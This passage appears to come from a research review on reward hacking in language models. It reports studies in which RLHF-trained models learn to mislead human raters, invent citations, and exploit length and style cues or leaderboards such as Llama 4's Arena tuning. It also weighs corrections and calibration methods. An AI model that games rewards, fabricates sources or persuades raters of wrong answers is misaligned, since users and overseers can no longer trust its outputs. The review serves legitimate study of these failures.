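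The replication has large gaps. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they have no evidence on whether people would accept fewer wrong answers from the repaired model. They also did not rerun the other question set-up or the programming task, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

### What each side can still claim

In their reply, the original researchers stand by the finding. They say cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long document, and point out that judges in earlier debate experiments did not see the full text either. The critics answer that those judges had other help deciding who was right. They also say the paper never mentions these choices. However,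 an appendix lists what one of the reward models received, and the passage is not on the list.

The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the language model. Raters of AI answers often don't check sources, so a reward model trained on their choices may have little information about which answers are true. But a chatbot that answers questions about a document normally has the document in its input. Removing the evidence and then rewarding a persuasive argument is hard to call standard practice, and the original paper contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with experiments designed to produce misleading models.

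The control experiment complicates the criticism slightly, because correctness improved when the reward depended on it. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model could still learn something useful from them when rewarded for correctness, and the reward model's inability to detect errors would be the more important fault. The paper does not report how much of the passages the model saw in that run.

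Human evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after training, even though they had the full passage and the reward models did not. Arguments optimised for a badly informed reward model therefore also worked on better-informed people, at least when they had only three minutes. This supports the narrower claim that training against a reward with little access to the truth can make errors harder for people to catch. We can't infer much from the size of the effect about training in which both models have the evidence they need.

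These objections apply less to the programming result, because its reward came from running the code. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit, and programs were capped at 384 tokens. The critics suspect that this encouraged dense, unreadable code but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. The programming result was statistically the weakest, though, because it relied on ten evaluators and the increase in their error rates was only just significant (p = 0.049).

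Neither side disputes that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from hired annotators. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a decline in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

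### Tuning a model for voters

Public leaderboards give developers another reason to please raters. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement promoted the Chatbot Arena score of an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, not the version that people could download. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the announcement in *llama 4*.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard, or fifth with style control. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. In the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena released, the experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for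 human preference".

Meta told reporters that it was experimenting with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the version as experimental.

Length and formatting alone don't explain the fall from second to 32nd place, since adjusting for them moved the experimental version only to fifth. Voters may also have liked its other qualities, including a friendlier tone, which style control did not measure at the time. The Decoder adds that score differences between models were often small, so a large change in rank can overstate the gap. Meta has not explained how it tuned the model, and the votes do not show whether its answers were less accurate.

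Developers can also exploit a leaderboard by testing many finished models and publishing only the best score, which is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before the Llama 4 release. Even if 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above the mean.

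Access to the voters' data can also help. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that adding even limited Arena data to a model's training raised its performance on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms. The researchers interpret this as fitting the model to the leaderboard more than improving its general quality. Some of the gain could still help people who ask questions like those of Arena's visitors.

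## Does post-training cause models to invent citations?

Post-trained models give far more answers with invented citations than base models (which have only learned to predict text), largely because they cite far more often. No experiment has yet shown that training rewards cause models to invent citations. The same pattern could appear if post-training only taught models to do what users ask.

### Inability and incentive

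One explanation for invented citations is that a model can't recall a suitable source, so it writes something that looks like one. In that case, a better memory or a search tool would solve the problem. The other is that if raters like answers that look sourced and rarely check the sources, training rewards an invented reference as much as a real one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a plausible fabrication is rewarded more than an admission of ignorance, but does not test this.

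The two explanations are compatible. Inability could explain why a model has no real source to cite, and incentive could explain why it then invents one instead of admitting that it has none.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a well-calibrated base model will state falsehoods about arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch, at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. But this result does not explain invented references, because most publications appear many times, in indexes, CVs and other papers. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause. A neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would.

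Models also seem to have information that could reveal when a citation is invented. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, 2023) found that, when asked follow-up questions about references they had given, models often named inconsistent authors for invented works but recalled who wrote the real ones. In the audit by Naser, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 88.9% for citations that a model repeated when asked the same thing again. However, both checks need several queries, so they don't show that a model can use this information while writing a single answer.

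### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that false answers survive post-training because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

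They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, an error costs three points, and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed how accuracy scores can discourage a useful fix. They had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so it would score worse on a leaderboard based on accuracy. But with a one-point penalty for each error, abstaining raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

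This argument applies only weakly to citations if graders check them, because an invented title rarely matches a real work and so earns almost nothing. Raters who don't check create a much stronger incentive. Suppose a citation earns one point unless a rater checks it and finds that the work does not exist, in which case it costs L points. If raters check a share c of citations, a citation with probability p of being real earns on average

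1 − (1 − p) · c · (1 + L)

If raters check 10% of citations, inventing a source raises the model's expected reward unless the penalty for being caught is at least nine times the gain from an unchecked citation. Participants in an experiment by Ding and colleagues checked citations in about that share of cited answers.

### Asking twelve models for sources

Zain Naboulsi tried to separate the two explanations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026), and registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. The study's 900 questions cover US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third concern well-known works, a third concern obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third have no correct citation.

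Models should be about equally unable to recall a source for the obscure questions and the unanswerable ones. Naboulsi reasoned that if this inability alone caused fabrication, models would behave similarly on both. But if training rewarded fabrication, post-training should increase it most on the obscure questions, where Naboulsi thought the incentive to invent a source would be strongest.

The twelve models, all with public weights, were four successive versions each of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. These were the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers), the model after preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers), and the final release. Each model answered every question under four conditions:

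- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a request for at least three detailed paragraphs
- the question with a note that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation

Software looked up each citation in several databases, and an AI judge with web search checked any the software could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one invented citation, so answers without citations counted as not fabricated.

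Naboulsi hand-checked 20 citations that the software had confirmed and found that 8 were invented. The AI judge therefore re-examined 6,852 other confirmed citations that could change an answer's label. The table shows the estimated share of post-trained models' answers with an invented citation, before and after this correction.

| Labels | Question alone | Longer answer requested | Citations requested |
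|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 34.3% | 45.5% | 73.8% |
| Original | 31.8% | 44.7% | 57.3% |

Asking for citations raised fabrication more than asking for a longer answer did with either set of labels, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the label correction. With the corrected labels, fabrication rose by about 39 points when citations were requested and 11 when a longer answer was. With the original labels, the increases were 26 and 13 points. Part of the increase from requesting citations occurs because answers with more citations have more chances to include an invented one.

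The note about uncertainty had the opposite effect, cutting fabrication on the unanswerable questions from 55.0% to 13.9% across all twelve models. Models were therefore often able to avoid inventing a source when they could not have known a correct one.

Other studies found that fabrication depends on the prompt. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-OSS-20B tended to give no article identifiers under a lenient prompt, but supplied untrustworthy ones, along with hedges, when the prompt demanded exactly three. Naser, whose audit included a condition without a request for citations, concluded that prompts seem to induce fabrication.

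### Results that did not fit the prediction

Invented citations became more common at two stages of post-training, and the increase was larger at supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the share of answers with an invented citation, averaged over the four prompts.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
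| Tülu 3 8B | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Between 60% and 68% of the total rise came during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. Preference optimisation added another 12 to 16 points. Supervised fine-tuning could still pass on raters' tastes if the example answers came from models already trained to please raters. It could also cause false answers by training a model on facts it does not know. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which this eventually increased the model's rate of false answers.

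The base models rarely cited anything, so their low fabrication rates don't show that they were more careful. Only 5.3% of answers from OLMo's base model had a citation, compared with 76.3% for the final release. When asked for citations, the base models mostly stopped citing, and their estimated fabrication rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%.

Naboulsi's figures also allow a rough comparison of only the answers that cited something. The share of these with an invented citation was 62% for OLMo's base model and 63% for its final release. For Tülu 3 70B it was 48% both before and after post-training, and for Tülu 3 8B it rose from 44% to 65%. So in two of the three families, post-training seems to have made models cite more often without making their answers with citations less reliable. The comparison isn't exact, because base and post-trained models may have cited sources on different questions.

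Fabrication rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works as on obscure questions, contrary to the prediction that it would concentrate on the obscure ones. On obscure questions, it rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. With each stage of training, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast on obscure questions as on well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21).

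The study was also smaller than planned. Naboulsi had registered 23 models but ran only 12, which cut the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size from 97.5% to 73%. Adding three more of the registered models raised that chance to 83% and lowered the ratio to 0.93, which was still not significantly different from 1 but was now in the opposite direction from the prediction.

This failed prediction is weak evidence against the incentive explanation. A rater who never checks sources would reward an invented citation equally in all three groups of questions, so a rise in all three fits that explanation at least as well as the predicted pattern. But such a rise also fits other explanations, so the study loses its main way of telling them apart.

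The base version of Qwen2.5 72B, one of the added models, behaved like the post-trained models. Asking it for citations raised its fabrication rate from 47.8% to 71.7%, while the rates of the other three base models fell. Naboulsi does not know why. Qwen's text-prediction data may already have contained many instructions and answers, but the study did not test this explanation.

In the larger set, the average for post-trained models rose from 35.2% to 74.9% when the prompt asked for citations, almost the same as in the smaller set. Asking for citations multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced this ratio to 2.28, so much of the difference came from post-trained models citing more.

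### Would a careless rater reward this?

Naboulsi also tested whether a rater who looked only at surface features would prefer the post-trained models' answers. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on Tülu answers using four features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and publication venues looked. Across 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo's base and final versions, the preference model chose the final version's answer 86% of the time.

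Almost all of this preference came from the number of citations. In the 904 pairs where both versions had the same number of citations, the model scored 856 as ties and chose the final version in 38 of the other 48. The experiment therefore doesn't show that realistic-looking references fool a rater.

The preference model was not trained on human votes, so its choices don't show how real raters behave. Voters on Search Arena favoured answers with more citations, whereas the researchers on SciArena penalised unsupported ones. Training on Search Arena votes could therefore reward invented citations more than training on SciArena votes would.

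### Signs of invention in a model's activations

In the remaining experiment, Naboulsi trained a simple classifier to detect invented citations from the activations of Tülu 3 8B. The classifier learned from the activations at some of the model's citations, and Naboulsi then tested it on citations from other questions. Given one invented and one real citation chosen at random, it rated the invented one as more suspect 89% of the time. A measure of question difficulty did little better than chance, so the classifier was not just detecting hard questions.

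A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations, so the signal seems to be specific to citations. Finding the signal does not show that the model uses it or that it amounts to knowledge that a source is fake. Naboulsi had the resources to test only this small model, in a compressed form.

### Following instructions as a rival explanation

Post-training teaches models to do what users ask. If a user asks for two citations and the model has no search tool and can't recall a suitable source, it can comply only by inventing them. This can happen even if post-training never rewarded the model for looking well sourced.

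Instruction-following would explain most of Naboulsi's results. Post-trained models responded strongly to the request for citations, most base models did not, and much of the rise came when models learned to imitate helpful answers. It would also explain why the note about uncertainty worked. The request for a longer answer controlled for length but not for instruction-following.

This explanation accounts less well for the invented citations in about a third of post-trained models' answers when the prompt contained only the question, though a question about a particular work may itself lead models to give a reference.

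### How reliable are the labels?

The labels are good enough to show large differences, but the exact rates are uncertain. In a hand-check of 150 citations, 78% of those labelled as fabricated were fabricated, and 78% of the fabricated ones had been labelled correctly. Naboulsi did the hand-check alone, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree.

The AI judge also became more likely to label citations as fabricated during the study, going from 37% early on to 49% to 50% later, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift differed between stages of training, and no significant difference between prompts. But in a separate test, the judge's search effort affected its labels differently under the note about uncertainty, so that note's effect is less certain.

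Legal citations were harder to check because the judge had no access to the case-law database that the software used. The judge checked only whether a work existed, so the results don't measure whether real sources supported the claims they were cited for. The study did not test closed commercial models.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether the reward causes fabrication, researchers would need to change only the reward during training. They could start with several copies of one fine-tuned model and give one copy extra reward for every citation, real or invented. They would give another copy no extra reward, and could give a third extra reward only for citations that exist and support its claims.

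If rewards cause fabrication, the copy of the model rewarded for every citation should invent more citations than the copy without that reward, including when the prompt doesn't ask for sources. A larger share of its citations should also be false. If instruction-following is the cause, the two copies should invent citations about equally often when the prompt asks for sources.

Researchers would also need to vary the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, where most of the rise occurred. They could train one group of models on answers that always supply a source, and another on answers that state when they have none. If only the second group learned to leave out citations they could not recall, the example answers would be an important cause of fabrication even without a reward.

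## What happens when a single cue is penalised or removed?

Corrections usually weaken the cue they target, but they can also make answers less accurate or change how much a model relies on another cue. In one experiment, a penalty on length made a small model much less accurate on open-ended questions and slightly more confident. Most published tests of corrections do not measure enough to rule out these side effects.

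### Three ways to correct a reward

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for length from the reward:

corrected reward = R(x, y) − α · L(y)

Here L(y) is the number of tokens in the answer, and the developer chooses α. If a reward model gives padding an extra 0.5 points per 100 tokens, setting α to 0.005 cancels the bonus. But the penalty also deducts 0.5 points for every 100 tokens of useful explanation, and the bonus can change during training as the model's answers change.

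Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, build the correction into the reward model. An ordinary reward model ends in a layer that turns its internal features into one score. ODIN's last layer has two outputs, or heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The model learns to predict people's choices from the sum of the two scores, while a second term in the loss separates them:

|corr(r_Q, L)| − corr(r_L, L)

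This term is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A third term discourages the two heads from using the same features. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

On held-out comparisons, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The table breaks down that accuracy by which answer people chose.

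| Reward model | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People chose the longer answer in 66% of the pairs. The figures therefore imply that ODIN still scored the longer answer higher about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. The overall correlation can still be near zero because it pools answers to different questions, whereas each pair contains two answers to the same question.

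ODIN still helped in training. When answers averaged at least 210 tokens, a GPT-4 judge scored models trained with ODIN higher than models trained with the ordinary reward model whose answers were the same length. Eight college students also preferred answers from models trained with ODIN to answers from models trained with a length penalty.

The third method adds training pairs that differ mainly in the cue. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote each result to remove the cue, so both versions in each pair were rewrites. The researchers labelled the version with the cue as worse and trained reward models further on these pairs. The reward models' disagreement with the majority of human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their general performance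 on a standard benchmark did not drop.

These labels treat the cue as bad in every case, which seems wrong for lists. The reward models strongly favoured lists, but their choices differed from people's in only about 15% of pairs. The results also cover only choices between existing answers, so they do not show how a language model would behave after training on the corrected reward.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

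Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did train a language model on a corrected reward. They used the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a recent Skywork reward model and the following formula:

corrected reward = R(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

The researchers tried three penalty strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8). At each strength, they trained four copies of the model with different random seeds and averaged the results. They measured confidence by asking the model for the probability that its answer was right.

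| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open-ended questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. At the stronger setting, the model was wrong more often on open-ended questions (95% confidence interval for accuracy, 29% to 52%), and its confidence predicted less reliably which answers were right. The changes at λ = 4 were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who tested only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

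Lamparth and colleagues argue that training shifted from favouring length to favouring confidence. Models tend to write more when they are unsure, partly because they add hedges, and reward models already penalise hedges. At λ = 8, the length penalty on a 12-token hedge lowers the reward by almost another full point.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence of harm. The gap between stated confidence and open-ended accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the reward model favoured more confident answers during training. They also did not measure whether the penalised models refused more questions, though they think this is unlikely. The experiment covers one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

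Miao and colleagues (2025), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, tested a similar penalty and found a different side effect. Answer quality still declined late in training, and they traced the remaining problem to overcautious refusals. The side effects of a length penalty may therefore be hard to predict.

### Classifying the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by how it affects the true quality of the trained model's answers and whether it changes any misleading cue other than the one it targets.

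| True quality | No other cue changes | Another cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The λ = 8 result is classed as harmful substitution. The definition of substitution includes any change in another cue, even a decrease, so the term does not always mean that a second bias has grown. A correction can also change category if developers estimate it from a different set of answers, such as one labelled by AI judges instead of people.

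### Why a fixed set of answers cannot settle the question

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by checking whether it scores the better answer in each pair higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The test result depends only on the reward model and the test answers, but the result of training also depends on the starting language model and on which features tend to occur together in its answers.

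A simplified version of their proof uses three features: length, confidence and quality. A faulty reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the test answers, the features are unrelated and vary equally, so removing length raises the correlation between the reward and true quality from 0.58 to 0.71, which looks like a clear improvement.

Suppose developers use this corrected reward to train four different language models. If the features are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and the drift penalty β is 1, training raises the average of each feature by the sum of its covariances with the rewarded features. The last three columns compare training on the corrected and original rewards.

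| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Effect on confidence | Effect on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the original reward raises confidence by 1 − 0.5, or 0.5, and quality by 1 + 0.25, or 1.25. The corrected reward raises each by 1. Rewarding length had been holding confidence down and pulling quality up, and the correction ended both effects. Yet the test result is the same in all four rows, since neither the reward models nor the test answers have changed. (The original proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls instead of rising, but the argument is the same.)

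A fixed test can still be useful, even though the proof shows that it can fail. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models, in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with later results. Developers can also estimate the outcome of training by reweighting the test answers, if those answers come from the language model they plan to train. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

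The same problem appears in practice. Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed estimating how reward usually varies with length and subtracting that amount from each score. Lamparth and colleagues applied this to five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers to a question. Across all answers to a set of general requests, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same request it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. On school mathematics problems, the correction lowered one reward model's accuracy by 3.6 points. Projecting length out of the reward models' activations worked better and reduced the correlation among answers to the same request for all five.

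Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. They also recommend repeating this with at least two starting models. Even then, the results apply only to the cues that were measured.

### Thirty published methods

The same researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting rewards and found none that reported enough evidence to establish a successful mitigation.

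- In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the new tests by Lamparth and colleagues.
- Twelve reported better answers after training or selection, but did not adequately measure changes in other cues.
- The other thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on answer quality.

No work in the survey measured confidence in the trained model's answers. The 30 methods did not necessarily all fail. A method that improves answers but slightly changes another cue may still be worth using, even though the survey's standard would not count it as a full success.

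Removing a cue can also remove useful information. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy on the WebGPT data fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

ODIN is one of the twelve with better answers, but later results are mixed. One team found no advantage over an ordinary reward model, though it compared answers of different lengths. Another found that ODIN did worse, but its ODIN model scored below even the starting model, so the training itself may have gone wrong.

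### Rewarding accurate confidence

A penalty on confident wording would have the same weakness as a penalty on length, because it would apply to right and wrong answers alike. A scoring rule can instead reward confidence that matches the chance of being right. One such rule is the Brier score, which penalises a stated probability c by

(c − o)²

where o is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right.

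| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The honest figure has the lowest average penalty. For any chance p of being right and stated confidence c, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is smallest when c equals p.

Used alone, the rule could let a model avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding one point for a correct answer prevents this, because the average reward becomes p² − (c − p)², where p is the chance of being right and c is the stated confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right then earns 0.36 for stating 60% confidence and 0.27 for claiming 90%, while a deliberately wrong answer earns at most zero.

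The rule requires someone to know which answers are correct, so it suits questions with an answer key but not the open-ended answers that raters struggle to check. If a rater mistakes a convincing error for a correct answer, the rule rewards high confidence in that error.

### Matching hedges to the model's own uncertainty

Another approach needs no answer key. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question, chose a hedge based on how consistent the answers were, and fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers.

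Suppose a model gives 1949 as the founding year of the People's Republic of China in seven of ten samples and 1947 in the other three. Each 1949 answer matches six of the other nine samples, so its confidence is 67% and its hedge is "likely". Each 1947 answer matches two of the other nine, so its confidence is 22% and its hedge is "unlikely".

The researchers measured how well the strength of the wording matched this confidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. Before fine-tuning, three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 to 0.53, or 0.55 to 0.59 when asked to express uncertainty. Fine-tuning on answers that included the hedge within the sentence raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest model's share of correct answers fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across the two versions of the method and three question sets.

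However, a model that answers 1947 every time will learn to express certainty, even if 1947 is wrong. The method can warn readers about an error only if the model's answers vary between attempts. Later training with a reward model that scores hedged answers lower could also undo the change.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch across 16 models between how confident their wording was and how consistently they answered. Methods that align confidence with accuracy sometimes made the mismatch worse, because matching accuracy can conflict with matching consistency. If a model always answers 1947 but is right on only half of such questions, an accuracy-based method would have it express 50% confidence, and a consistency-based method would have it express near certainty. Prompts that told models to reflect on their confidence improved the match between wording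 and consistency by up to 61%, without training.

### Helping human raters check

Developers can also help raters judge whether answers are true, instead of correcting the reward. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of help on 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 claims designed to be hard to verify. Some saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Others saw a short explanation in which GPT-3.5 used those passages to argue that the claim was true or false. Some saw both the passages and the explanation, and another group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

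The table shows how often people judged claims correctly, depending on whether GPT-3.5's single explanation reached the right verdict.

| Help | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Contrasting explanations | 73% | 56% |

Overall, explanations and passages worked about equally well (74% and 73%), but people took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Some said explanations looked convincing because they quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

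Explanations would look more useful on average if models were more accurate. In these results, people's accuracy was 8 points higher with explanations than with passages when the explanations were right, and 19 points lower when they were wrong, so explanations improve overall accuracy if the AI is wrong less than about 30% of the time. If it were wrong 5% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would be 84% accurate with explanations and 78% with passages. But they would still accept 65% of the wrong verdicts with explanations, compared with 46% with only passages. Training a model on their judgments could then reward whatever made those errors convincing.

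Contrasting explanations reduced this overreliance, but they also made people less accurate when the single explanation was right. GPT-3.5 could argue well for a false claim. For example, it supported a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by inventing a third-place ranking, when Torre was fifth. Contrasting explanations were not significantly better than passages, whether the single explanation was right or wrong.

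Agreement with a wrong explanation fell from 65% to 57% when passages were added, but the difference was not significant with only 16 people in each group. In the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, sources had a similarly small effect on agreement with wrong answers that came with explanations. In both experiments, most people still followed the wrong answer even when they were shown the evidence.

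Prompting people to check answers may help them use that evidence. Si and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that making people stop and think can reduce overreliance on AI. Hedges seem to work partly this way, since first-person hedges led people to search the internet more often in the medical experiment.

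## Can training reward citations that do support the claim?

Yes, several research teams have trained models to give more citations that support their claims, by checking whether each cited source supports the claim and basing the reward on the result. But a supported claim can still be false, and models can earn some of these rewards without relying on the evidence they cite.

### Making a citation costly to fake

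A model can attach an invented reference to a false claim as easily as to a true one. A real quotation that supports the claim is harder to supply, because someone must have published the words.

The value of requiring a supporting quotation depends on how often the available sources support false claims. Suppose 60% of a model's claims are true, and it can find a supporting quotation for 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. A claim with a supporting quotation is then true 87% of the time. If the model could find support for half of the false claims, that figure would fall to 73%.

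### Quotations the model cannot invent

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation. The system sends the user's question to Google Search and shows the model the pages it finds. The model then writes an answer, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. While the model writes the quotation, the software allows only text that appears in the page, so the model cannot invent or alter a quotation.

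Paid raters compared pairs of answers. They marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the answer they preferred.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported. They trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict raters' preferences and whether an answer was plausible and supported. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gave the model's answers, with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. They also tested best-of-N selection with this reward model.

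The table shows how often raters found the answers both plausible and supported.

| Version of GopherCite | Short factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, single answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, single answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for explanations) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

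Human-written answers to the factual questions, with evidence chosen by people, scored 83.5%. Each test had only about 120 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. But selecting among many answers clearly helped.

GopherCite can also reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score falls below a threshold. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, more than 90% of its remaining factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported.

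Slightly earlier, OpenAI had taken a similar approach in *WebGPT*. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write an answer based on them. They wanted the quotations to help raters judge accuracy without doing their own research. But they trained the reward model only to predict which answer raters preferred overall, so no separate part of the reward measured whether the quotations supported the answer. People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of humans using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, even though the researchers had removed WebGPT's citations for the Reddit comparison.

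### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues warn that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. The original Gopher model, which gave no quotations, produced true and informative answers 21.2% of the time.

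When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations were real and matched the answers. The true answer about Red Bull is harder to support, because few pages state that the drink does not make people grow wings. Requiring a quotation can therefore favour a false answer over a true one.

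The gap between supported and true answers is probably smaller for ordinary questions, since TruthfulQA was built to provoke errors. WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Unlike GopherCite, WebGPT could search several times per question, and its training examples included answers that avoided the question. They also used different base models, so we can't tell from their scores which of these differences mattered.

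### Letting software check the support

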